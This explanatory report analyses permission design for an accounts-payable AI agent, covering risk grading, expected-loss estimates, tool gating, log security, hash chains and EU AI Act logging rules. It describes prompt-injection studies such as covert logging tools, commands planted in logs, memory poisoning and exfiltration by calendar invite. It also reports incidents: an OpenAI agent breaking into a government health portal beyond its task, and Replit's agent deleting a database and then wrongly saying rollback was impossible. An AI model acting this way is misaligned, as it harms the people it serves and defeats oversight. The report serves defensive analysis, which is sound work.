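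If every web request is a write, however, an agent that researches suppliers online needs write permission, and only lookups in closed systems remain read-only. Meta offers a way to keep some of the convenience. In its example, a travel assistant may visit web addresses returned by trusted sources, but not addresses it has constructed itself. An attacker is then much less likely to get prices into an address, and the agent can still read most of what it needs.

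A label on a tool also cannot cover data sent without a tool. In the logo example, the clerk's window sent the request. An auditor who checked only the agent's tools and credentials would find two genuine reads and miss the leak.

In other cases, harm can occur without any data leaving the company. Suppose a forged email claims that the packaging supplier has changed banks. The agent, which can only read, reports the new account number as a fact, and the clerk updates the ledger and pays 4,800 euros to a thief. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response as a less serious consequence of prompt injection, but here it costs the company as much as a bad payment by the agent would have. Read-only access is supposed to protect the company by giving the clerk a chance to check, as it did here, but this works only if she compares the account number with something other than the agent's report.

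Reading alone can also be a breach. Suppose a junior clerk asks the agent about last month's costs, and `read_ledger` runs on a bookkeeper's login that can open the payroll accounts. The clerk now knows her colleagues' salaries. No data has left the company, and correct labels on all six tools would not have prevented the breach. The login was genuine, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions someone has authorised.

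### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government website. The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had been assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a public portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's health insurance scheme.

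OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that the agent had accessed public and non-public files, and said that officials did not believe it had reached personal information (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

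Because of the test file, this incident involved writing as well as reading. Someone who draws the line at writing could fairly add that the instructions to the server were also external writes, and that an agent without permission to send them could not have got in here. But if the portal had left the same files open by mistake, the agent could have read them using only ordinary requests. The Australian government's complaint was mainly about access to files it had not meant to release.

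No attacker seems to have been involved, either. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said that its models had been trying to look up answers and took actions the company did not intend. Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two addresses such a case, since both concern agents tricked by an outsider, and Meta states that its rule cannot prevent an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. Information-flow defences would also have had little to detect if they protected only OpenAI's own secrets, because the files were moving towards the agent.

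The loss of secrecy was small. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, which the government has since made public. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the information "not particularly sensitive". Most of the known burden came from responding to the incident. The government closed the portal, moved its data to more secure systems and began a forensic investigation. *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (Jose, 2026) reports that in November the government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting of such incidents by AI companies and possible changes to criminal law.

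The case is stronger evidence that unauthorised reading can go unnoticed. The government's systems did not detect the access. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent evaluation and training runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The email went to a public inbox, and the agency took almost 36 hours to deal with it. A person who checked the agent's answer in June might not have noticed anything either, because the figures on medical spending could have been correct whichever files the agent had opened.

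## The view that the destination of a write matters most

The two-way rule and Meta's Rule of Two both treat writing a log line the same as making a payment, although a mistake in a payment can cost far more. A third view is that the restrictions on each write should depend on where it goes and what the company can do about it afterwards. On this view, the company might let the agent write log lines freely, limit its ledger entries and hold its payments for a clerk to review.

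Official guidance often takes this approach. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it reads or writes, whether its effect is reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, lists the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions and the agent's autonomy as factors in its risk.

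### Four questions about each write

For the accounts-payable agent, the company could ask four questions about each write:

- Who relies on the result? A developer may glance at the run log, but the bank acts on a payment instruction at once.
- Can anyone undo it? The company can correct its own ledger but needs someone else's help to get a payment back.
- How soon will someone notice an error? A supplier who hasn't been paid will complain, while one who has been paid twice may not.
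- Does a law attach to the record? If so, an error may bring a penalty as well as the cost of correcting it.

The second question needs a precise meaning of "undo". In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever made the change must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. A message to a supplier fails the last condition as soon as the supplier reads it. If exact restoration is impossible, the company may still be able to compensate for the error at a limited cost, which Waghmare and Sufi treat as a separate and riskier class. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that scores calls on similar distinctions. A call scores well if another call reverses it, less well if another call only makes up for it with some loss,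 and zero if it has an effect outside the system.

Undoing a write can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else edit the same file, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the other person's work in all eight cases. Similarly, if the company removes a false entry by restoring this morning's copy of the accounts, it loses everything the clerk has posted since.

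*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose first author is a former head of the US banking regulator, grades 12 classes of actions by how reversible they are. It grades internal notes as reversible, messages to customers as hard to reverse, and payments as irreversible. Filings with a regulator are also graded irreversible, and they have legal effect. A trade that the bank can still cancel counts as partially reversible, so the grade depends on the bank's terms as well as the tool.

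Checking where a write goes can also reveal harm that a list of forbidden tools would miss. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested a defence that removed an agent's email tool. The usual measure recorded no successful attacks, but in one run the agent had delivered the message by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. A rule covering every write to an outside address would have applied to the invitation.

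### Expected loss over a year

The answers to the four questions can go into an estimate of what a permission costs:

expected loss = N × p × (1 − c) × L

N is the number of calls a year, p is the share that are wrong, c is the share of errors that someone catches or reverses in time, and L is the loss from each remaining error. The first and last questions mostly determine L, and the other two determine c. The table assumes 10,000 calls of each kind a year, of which 0.5% are wrong. All its figures are invented to show the method.

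| Write | Errors a year | Caught or reversed in time | Errors left | Loss from each | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log line | 50 | 90% | 5 | $20 | $100 |
| Ledger entry | 50 | 80% | 10 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Payment | 50 | 30% | 35 | $5,000 | $175,000 |

The agent makes 50 mistakes in every row, yet mistakes in payments cost 1,750 times as much as mistakes in log lines. This is the best argument for grading by destination, because the whole difference comes from what happens after the write. If the company bought a model that made half as many mistakes, those in payments would still cost it $87,500 a year. If it kept the old model but held each payment for a day, it would catch 90% of the errors and the cost would fall to $25,000.

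Some schemes assign weights to tools instead of estimating dollar losses. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives a tool that reads internal data a weight of 0.5 and one that makes an irreversible write, such as a wire transfer, a weight of 5.0. Weights are easier to agree on, but adding them up can mislead, because ten internal lookup tools would count as much as one tool for wiring money. The paper therefore replaces the sum with a formula that limits how much a large number of tools can add.

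### The worst loss in one run

The average annual loss doesn't show how much the company could lose in a single year. If the agent's payment errors were independent of each other, the number left uncorrected would usually be between 23 and 47 a year, so the company could plan for losses of roughly $115,000 to $235,000. If the errors all came from one fault that occurred about one year in ten and misdirected 500 payments, the long-run error rate would still be 0.5% and the expected loss would still be $175,000 a year. But the company would lose nothing in nine years out of ten and $1.75 million in the other.

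An attacker makes the average even less useful. The 0.5% describes honest mistakes, but an attacker who finds wording that fools the model can reuse it on many invoices. He will also ask for the largest amount likely to pass and try to delay discovery, which raises L and lowers c.

The company therefore needs a second measure:

worst loss in one run = calls before detection × cap per call

The cap is the most that one call can lose, and something outside the model has to enforce it. At 10,000 payments a year, the agent makes about 40 each working day. If the runtime blocks payments above $10,000 and a clerk checks the bank statement every evening, the worst loss is 40 × $10,000, or $400,000. If she checks every hour of an eight-hour day, the worst loss falls to $50,000. Neither figure depends on how often the model makes mistakes.

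However, 40 payments a day is only the agent's normal pace, and an agent stuck in a loop could make that many in minutes. The company can rely on the calculation only if the runtime also limits how many payments the agent can make in a given time. Without limits on both the size and the speed of transactions, the company could lose as much as the bank lets the agent spend. Hsu and colleagues list both limits among their controls.

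Hsu and colleagues also warn that agents built on the same platform can share a fault, such as a compromised tool or a credential that allows too much. If five payment agents share such a fault, the worst loss rises from $400,000 to $2 million, unless the bank also limits the account they share. The measure works less well for `email_supplier`, because a single message can disclose the whole price list, and that loss is hard to cap in dollars.

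### How rare irreversible actions are

Expected loss depends on how often agents take actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public service. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop.

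These figures suggest that a company could control the most dangerous calls without slowing down most of an agent's work, but they are rough. Claude, Anthropic's model, rated each call in isolation, so the ratings would miss a series of harmless-looking calls that added up to something serious. All the calls came from one provider's customers, and some may have been simulations. Claude also sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. The three shares are separate, so they don't show whether people were supervising the irreversible calls.

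The average is also a poor guide to an accounts-payable agent, because nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files many times in one task. Handling the packaging supplier's invoice takes seven calls, including the final ledger entry that closes the debt. Two of the seven (29%), the email and the payment, are irreversible in Anthropic's sense.

Claude also rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records for users averaged 4.4, while trading cryptocurrency autonomously averaged 2.2. Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons, but they suggest that reading can be dangerous even when writes are graded.

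If irreversible calls are rare, grading should also spare people from approving harmless ones. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 1,209 recorded runs without attacks. Asking for approval before every write would have caused 1,895 interruptions. Their graded system let through writes that it considered fully restorable, but would have caused 1,904. Few writes in these runs seem to have qualified as restorable, and the system also asked for approval of some web visits that might leak data. The number of approvals avoided therefore depends on the agent's work. The invoice needs five writes, and letting the log line through would spare the clerk one approval.

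### Withholding a tool until its use is authorised

A grade can also determine which tools the model sees. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) proposes risk-aware causal gating, which hides risky tools until someone has authorised their use. Low-risk tools only read, or affect nothing beyond the agent's own working state. Medium-risk tools make reversible changes to the user's data. High-risk tools do something irreversible, reach outsiders or move money. Each medium- or high-risk tool also has a condition attached, such as a confirmed payment for a tool that transfers funds.

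At each step, the runtime does the following:

1. It works out which sequences of tools would lead from the agent's present state to the user's goal.
2. It scores each sequence and chooses the one with the lowest score. The score is the number of steps plus λ times the total risk, where a low-risk tool counts 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The company chooses λ. At the default of 2, one high-risk tool adds 8 to the score, so the runtime prefers a safe route even if it is seven steps longer.
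3. It shows the model only the next tool in that sequence, and leaves the tool out if it is risky and its condition is not yet met.
4. If nothing is left to show, it offers a tool that can obtain the authorisation, such as one that asks the user to confirm the payment. If there is no such tool, it stops and asks for a person's help.

Only a trusted source, such as the user's confirmation or a system check, may satisfy the condition. Text in an email may not.

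Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method in a simulated office with 100 tools for email, calendars and files. They used 102 ordinary tasks and 80 in which a high-risk tool looked useful before anyone had authorised it. For each of those 80, they wrote three versions of an injected instruction, for a total of 240 attacks on each method. The first agent they tested was a simple program that followed the injected instruction whenever the tool it required was visible.

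| What the agent could see | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All tools | 100% |
| The ten tools that best matched the request | 100% |
| Every tool that could run at that point | 75% |
| The next tool on the shortest route to the goal | 25% |
| The next tool, chosen with risk grades and authorisation | 0% |

The agent completed all its ordinary work with every method in the table. But when λ was set to 0.5, the runtime chose short routes through tools that it then had to withhold, and half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed.

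Each of seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon made the attacker's call in 25% of trials with the shortest-route method, but none did with gating. The models used about 17% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, with gating because it sometimes added a confirmation step.

The zero is unsurprising, because a model cannot call a tool that the runtime has withheld. The 25% also comes from the design of the test, in which 20 of the 80 tasks had a shortcut through an unauthorised tool. So the experiment shows that the mechanism works, but not how many real attacks it would stop. When the injected text could forge the authorisation, the success rate with gating went back up to 25%, so the mechanism depends on preventing such forgery.

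Gating doesn't check a tool's arguments once someone has authorised the tool. If the clerk confirms only that the packaging supplier's invoice is due, the agent gets `send_payment` and may still use an account number from a forged email. To prevent this, she would also have to confirm the account and the amount, and the runtime would have to refuse a payment that didn't match them.

### Disagreement and drift

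One objection is that the grades are subjective. Sufi reviewed 148 of the grades in Waghmare and Sufi's draft list of public tools. The review kept 75, raised 67 and lowered 6. This isn't a proper test of agreement, since Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved grades that an AI system had suggested. The reasons for the differences included whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could reverse it, which depend on where a company uses the tool.

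Agreement seems easier when those surroundings are fixed. Owiredu-Ashley had three language models grade 188 recorded runs from the same simulated office on a seven-level scale. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.91. Half of the runs contained nothing harmful, which probably made the task easier. When an agent did something harmful and then something worse, such as sending a file to an attacker and then deleting it, all three models missed the escalation. A company that grades its tools one at a time could easily make the same mistake.

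Many disagreements also won't change the decision. If the invented loss for each bad payment were ten times too high, payments would cost $17,500 a year, slightly less than ledger entries but still 175 times as much as log lines. On these figures, the company can confidently treat log lines more lightly than payments, but it can't be confident about ranking payments above ledger entries. When people disagree about a grade, they can take the higher one, as Iyer and Suresh Babu's two annotators did. One of the annotators' disputes was over a tool for changing calendar events, because changing an event might move a legal deadline.

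Grading individual calls instead of tools would settle some disputes. In *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), the same tool can receive different grades depending on its arguments. The company could likewise grade a 48-euro payment to a long-standing supplier lower than a 48,000-euro payment to a new account.

Drift is harder to deal with, because a grade can become wrong without anyone touching the tool. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes an agent that helps the company respond to incidents. It could read system logs, post messages on the company's internal chat and draft documents, but it couldn't edit or delete anything. In November 2025, Anthropic gave it a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause of the fault and, on its own initiative, messaged a code-writing agent to ask for a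 fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so no harm followed, but sending a chat message had become a way to start a change to the company's software.

The same could happen to `post_journal_entry` if the company installs a program that automatically pays every bill the ledger shows as due. The agent's tool, code and credential stay the same, but a false entry now moves money. Hsu and colleagues propose that a company's claims about an agent's reliability expire after a set period, or sooner if the agent's model, tools or credentials change significantly. A new payment program changes none of those, and whoever installs it may not know that an agent writes to the ledger. The company would catch the problem only if it also reviewed the agent's grades whenever it connected a new program to a record that the agent can change.

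## Whether writing to an internal log is harmless

`append_run_log` looks like the least dangerous of the accounts-payable agent's four write tools. Writing a log line doesn't move money or send anything to a supplier. If the agent wrongly notes that an invoice matches its order, it can add a correction underneath, and the mistake may waste a few minutes of a developer's time. In the invented figures used earlier, mistaken log lines cost the company $100 a year and mistaken payments cost it $175,000.

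The argument that writing to an internal log is harmless holds if developers read the log when something breaks and nobody uses it for anything else. But companies also give logs to other agents, use them to trigger automatic repairs and rely on them to investigate accidents. Each of these uses increases the harm a bad log line can do.

### Two logs of the same run

It matters whether the model or the runtime writes the log. When the agent calls `append_run_log`, the model decides whether to write a line and what to put in it. The runtime can also keep its own log without involving the model, and the two logs of one run may look quite different.

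| What happened | Log written by the agent | Log written by the runtime |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid the right supplier | "Invoice matches order, paid" | `send_payment`, supplier 311, 4,800 euros |
| The agent paid the wrong supplier without noticing | "Invoice matches order, paid" | `send_payment`, supplier 113, 4,800 euros |
| The agent paid twice after a lost connection | "Invoice matches order, paid" | Two calls to `send_payment` |
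| The agent held the payment back | "Bank details have changed, not paid" | No call to `send_payment` |

The runtime's log is better evidence of what the agent did, while the agent's log may explain why, as in the last row. The runtime's log misses calls that run on the model provider's servers, unless the provider reports them, and it may reduce an hour's work in a shell to a list of commands. But the agent doesn't need write permission for the runtime's log, so a company that only wants a record of calls can remove `append_run_log`.

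### Secrets in the log

Suppose only bookkeepers may open the ledger, but every developer can search the log. The agent looks up a supplier in the ledger and, to explain its decision, logs the agreed price and the supplier's bank details. The developers can now read both, although nobody attacked the company and the log entry is accurate. The earlier table of permitted writes let the agent log anything it had read, on the assumption that the log was as secret as the ledger, which is not true here.

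An attacker can also supply the log. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested agents connected to an ordinary tool server, such as PayPal's, and to a second server that an attacker controlled. The attacker used the description of one tool on the second server to tell the model to finish each task by calling another tool there, `save_logs`. The call was to include the user's request, the name of the server that had handled it, that server's response and the agent's answer.

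The experiment covered four models, five ordinary servers and 555 requests. GPT-5 never made a valid tool call on two of the servers. In the other 18 combinations of model and server, agents sent the log in 63% to 100% of runs. In 16 of those combinations, the task completion rate changed by less than seven percentage points, so a user who checked only whether the work was done probably wouldn't have noticed. All four models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

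The wording of the instruction greatly affected how often it worked. With GPT-4o on GitHub's tools, a bare instruction to call the logging tool worked at most 12% of the time. Adding a reason raised this to as much as 30%, and compliance was the most effective reason. An instruction that also specified when to log and stated that the step was mandatory worked 67% of the time. Three defences that Hu and colleagues tried, including having another model check tool descriptions, left the success rate above 55%, compared with 63% without a defence.

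*Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP* reports that agents called a covert logging tool in 90.7% of 360 interactions, and that the tool captured every banking operation they carried out through other servers.

In both experiments the log belonged to the attacker, so each log entry was an external write. A runtime that let agents log only to the company's own system would have blocked these writes. The experiments show that a model may hand over a full record of its work because a tool description calls this logging. They don't show how often a company's own logs leak, since neither experiment tested one.

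The company can reduce the damage by logging less. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, labels and hashes (short codes computed from a text), with pointers to the full content, because logging everything is expensive at scale. A log line might hold an invoice number and the hash of the invoice, and only people with access to the invoice store could open the invoice itself. Hashing doesn't hide short values well, though, because a developer can hash every plausible price until one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and keeping that number in the invoice store.

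### Text that another agent reads

Outsiders write part of many logs. Anyone who sends a request to a server chooses the file names and search terms in it, and *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that an accurate log reproduces these word for word for whatever reads it. If a language model reads the log, the sender can use that text for prompt injection.

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested how agents that debug cloud software react to such text. One planted entry reported a permissions error. Its "resolution" cited an invented company procedure and included a command that would have given an account much wider powers. Shah wrote 32 planted texts and tried each five times on eight models. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect. The table shows how often the agent's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one, and how often agents issued any dangerous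 command after reading harmless logs.

| Model | Planted command, agent free to fix faults | Planted command, agent told only to investigate and report | Dangerous command after harmless logs, agent free to fix faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
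| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Despite its zeros, Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials with planted text in the log. The last column is also worrying, because nobody had planted anything in those logs. Some of these harmless logs described finished repairs, and an agent may mistake the record of a repair for an instruction to repeat it.

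Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts outside a log. Shah suggests that timestamps and error codes make an injected command look like normal operations.

An agent that can only read logs can't carry out a planted command, which supports the two-way rule. But *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studies attacks on a model that has no tools and only classifies or summarises security events. An outsider without a password can send traffic that ends up in the log to try to make the model describe a break-in as harmless. If this works, the security team may respond too late.

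Shah's percentages are closer to an upper bound than a forecast. The agents could issue any command, the planted texts were handmade, and Shah counted commands as dangerous if they matched a list of patterns that nobody had validated. Shah also put the text straight into the logs. In accounts payable, an attacker who writes an invoice would first have to get the agent to copy his text into its log.

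Research on agent memory, the notes that an agent keeps between sessions, comes closer to that case. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process with two equations:

M(t) = U(M(t−1), τ(t))

c(t+1) = ρ(M(t), x(t+1))

After each session, a procedure updates the agent's memory using a record of everything that happened, including what the agent read. When the next session starts, the agent is given notes from memory that seem relevant to the new request. An attacker can therefore get a sentence into the memory without having access to it, by putting the sentence in a forged invoice that the agent reads. The sentence enters the session record, can survive the memory update, and can return in a later session when the agent is handling a different invoice.

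It is uncertain how often memory poisoning would succeed. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites an earlier attack that reportedly got its text into memory more than 95% of the time and achieved its goal more than 70% of the time on most datasets, but criticises the tests as largely idealised. Poisoning is also hard to prevent through design. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents handle long tasks better when they save and retrieve notes freely, but that this gives attackers more opportunities.

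None of the accounts-payable agent's tools can read its log, so `append_run_log` isn't a form of memory yet. But the company has a good reason to make it one. If a run stops between a payment and the final ledger entry, the next run could find the payment in the log and avoid paying again. The company could make this safer by letting agents read only fixed fields, such as an invoice number and a status from a short list, and putting the agent's explanations in a separate field that only people see.

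### Log lines that set off other programs

An ordinary program can also act on a log. Suppose the company installs a program that searches the log for "payment failed" and sends the payment again. The bank is slow to reply, the agent wrongly logs a failure, and the packaging supplier receives 4,800 euros twice. The agent has in effect ordered the second payment by making a false entry in an internal log.

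*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack on a coding agent that chooses software libraries by their success rate in automatic reports. The attacker sends false reports that a secure library keeps failing and a malicious one works, and the agent begins to recommend the malicious one. To detect this, the paper suggests comparing the reports sent with those received, and checking whether one source accounts for most of the reported failures.

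Something similar happened in experiments described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Researchers used crafted requests to plant misleading entries in the monitoring data of agents that run computer infrastructure, and the agents then compromised their own systems. A filter that accounted for the data's structure blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance.

The retry program would be safer if it checked with the bank whether the payment had gone through, because the log line would then trigger only a check. The danger comes from the systems people have set up to act on what an agent writes, as with Anthropic's incident-response agent, whose chat messages came to trigger software changes.

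### What the Replit agent told its user

After an accident, people often ask the agent what happened, and its answer may be wrong. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted SaaStr's live database. Jason Lemkin, who was using the agent, asked it whether he could restore the data with a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state. In posts quoted by the AI Incident Database, he wrote that the agent told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. He then found that the rollback worked.

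Press reports differ on whether Lemkin recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he did, while California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that he could not roll back the changes. The same California Insider article reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups. Lemkin's later posts, which are better evidence, support Fortune's account.

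The reason the agent was wrong about the rollback is less clear. Lemkin accused it of a cover-up that included fabricated reports and user data, according to SFist (2025). But Fortune describes him as unsure whether the agent had made up its answer or didn't know what was possible. Either way, if Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could recover.

Replit then began automatically separating test and live databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes give users less reason to depend on the agent's statements, but don't make those statements more accurate.

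These reports don't describe the agent changing a log. But an agent with permission to edit its log could turn a false account into the official one, even without intending to deceive anyone. For example, an agent told to tidy up a long log might merge two lines that look like duplicates and so remove the only sign that it had paid a supplier twice.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

Append-only storage lets users add entries but not change or delete them. The storage system has to enforce this, because a tool named `append_run_log` may use a login that can also overwrite the file. An administrator with enough authority may still be able to bypass the restriction and alter old entries, but a hash chain makes such changes detectable.

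In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here h(i) is the hash stored with entry i, and H is the function that computes it. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a toy function that uses only the amount in each entry. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the amount, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from h(0) = 1.

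| Entry | Amount in euros | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paid supplier 311 | 4,800 | 31 × 1 + 4,800 = 4,831 | 843 |
| 2. Paid supplier 208 | 12,500 | 31 × 843 + 12,500 = 38,633 | 747 |
| 3. Paid supplier 350 | 920 | 31 × 747 + 920 = 24,077 | 149 |

Suppose supplier 208 billed only 1,250 euros but was paid 12,500, and someone hides the overpayment by changing the amount in entry 2 to 1,250. An auditor who recalculates that entry's hash gets 464, but the log still has 747. If the person also replaces 747 with 464, the auditor finds a mismatch at entry 3 instead, where she gets 349 and the log has 149.

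The person can also replace 149 with 349. The chain is then consistent, so the auditor can't detect the change from the log alone. She can detect it if the company sent a copy of the latest hash, 149, to a system that neither the agent nor the person could alter.

Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If someone removes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still have correct hashes, and nothing in them shows that a third entry existed. The outside copy also reveals this deletion, because the log now ends in 747 instead of 149. But the copy protects only the entries made before it, so if the company sends one every hour, someone could remove up to an hour of entries undetected.

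A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the agent wrote it, or that the agent logged everything it did. An agent that pays the wrong supplier and logs nothing still leaves a valid chain. Hash-chaining is therefore more useful for the runtime's log, because the model can't leave calls out of it.

### When a log becomes a legal record

A company can usually decide for itself how long to keep a debugging log. The EU's AI Act takes away some of that freedom for systems it classes as high-risk. The amended text published in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains these duties:

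- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.
- Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, may set a different period. Financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law must keep the logs with the documents that this law requires.

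Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years under Article 18, but that period doesn't apply to the logs.

None of these duties applies yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, under the amending regulation reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A system in use before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cite delays to technical standards and to national supervision as reasons for amending the Act.

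The accounts-payable agent would probably not count as high-risk, because paying suppliers' bills isn't one of the uses in Annex III, but an agent that assessed individual customers' creditworthiness probably would. Its operator could then break the law by deleting old log lines that it could otherwise have deleted freely. Other rules may apply to a log, including record-keeping rules for US broker-dealers, and a company facing a lawsuit may have to preserve any log that could serve as evidence.

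The Act's wording on automatic recording of events fits a log written by the runtime better than one written by the agent, because the model may fail to call `append_run_log`. Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't require append-only storage or a hash chain.

Keeping logs can also conflict with a duty to erase personal data. If the log holds only a hash of a document and a pointer to it, the company can delete the document and the random number used in the hash and still verify the log's hash chain. A lawyer may still have to decide whether the remaining hash counts as personal data.

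### Letting the agent log without approval

The company can reasonably let the agent call `append_run_log` without asking anyone if all of these conditions hold:

- The login behind the tool can add entries but can't change or delete them.
- Everyone who can read the log may also read the information that the agent puts in it.
- Other agents, and the agent's own later runs, treat the text as information from outside and never as authority to act.
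- No program pays, repairs or changes anything because of a log line alone.
- The runtime keeps a separate log that the agent can't alter.

The agent's tool list doesn't show whether these conditions hold. An auditor can test the first with the login, but for the others she has to find out who and what reads the log, and check again when that changes. If a condition fails, the company should grade the tool by the worst thing a log line can now cause, which is a payment once the retry program is installed.

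The evidence is better on whether these failures can happen than on how often they do. The experiments on logging tools and planted text used attacks researchers designed. They don't show how often agents copy secrets into ordinary company logs, or how often agents alter their logs when they have permission to. A company could measure one of the risks by putting a harmless marked instruction in each of 1,000 test invoices. It would count how many times the agent copied the instruction into its log, and how many times a second agent that read the log obeyed it. If the first agent copied the instruction from 10% of the invoices and the second agent obeyed 10% of those copies, the second agent would obey the instruction 10 times in 1,000.

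## What changes when an agent writes to regulated financial records

When the accounts-payable agent makes a mistake with `post_journal_entry`, the company can usually correct it without outside help, as it could in any other database. But the law requires many companies to keep accurate books, to have checks that catch errors, and in some cases to preserve what a record contained before it was changed. A company can get into legal trouble over an entry that loses it no money. It may also have to report a problem if its agent can post entries that nobody checks, even if every entry so far has been correct.

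### A $48,000 insurance invoice

Suppose the company is listed in the US. At the start of January, it receives a $48,000 invoice for a year's insurance, and the agent posts the whole amount as a January expense.

| The agent's entry | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance expense | $48,000 | |
| Accounts payable | | $48,000 |

The accounting software accepts the entry because its debits equal its credits, as double-entry bookkeeping requires. The supplier and the amount are also correct. But a company should count a cost as an expense in the period it covers, and only $4,000 of the premium covers January. The other $44,000 is an asset because it pays for eleven months of insurance that the company hasn't used yet.

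| The correct entry | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance expense | $4,000 | |
| Prepaid insurance | $44,000 | |
| Accounts payable | | $48,000 |

The agent has made January's expense $44,000 too high, and the company's assets and profit before tax $44,000 too low. If a clerk notices the error in January, she can correct it with one entry that debits prepaid insurance and credits insurance expense for $44,000. In each of the next eleven months, another entry moves $4,000 from prepaid insurance to expense.

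If nobody notices, the accounts show no insurance expense from February to December. Profit is therefore $4,000 too high in each of those months, which gradually offsets the original error, so the total for the calendar year is right. The first-quarter accounts, however, overstate the expense by $36,000. If the policy had started in December instead, the annual accounts would overstate the expense by the full $44,000.

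The correction becomes harder once the company closes January, locking the month against new entries so that its reports don't change. Someone with enough authority can reopen the month. Otherwise, the clerk makes the correction in February, with a debit of $40,000 to prepaid insurance and a credit of $40,000 to insurance expense. Together, the two months then show the correct expense of $8,000. But January still shows $48,000 and February shows minus $40,000, so both months look wrong to a manager comparing them.

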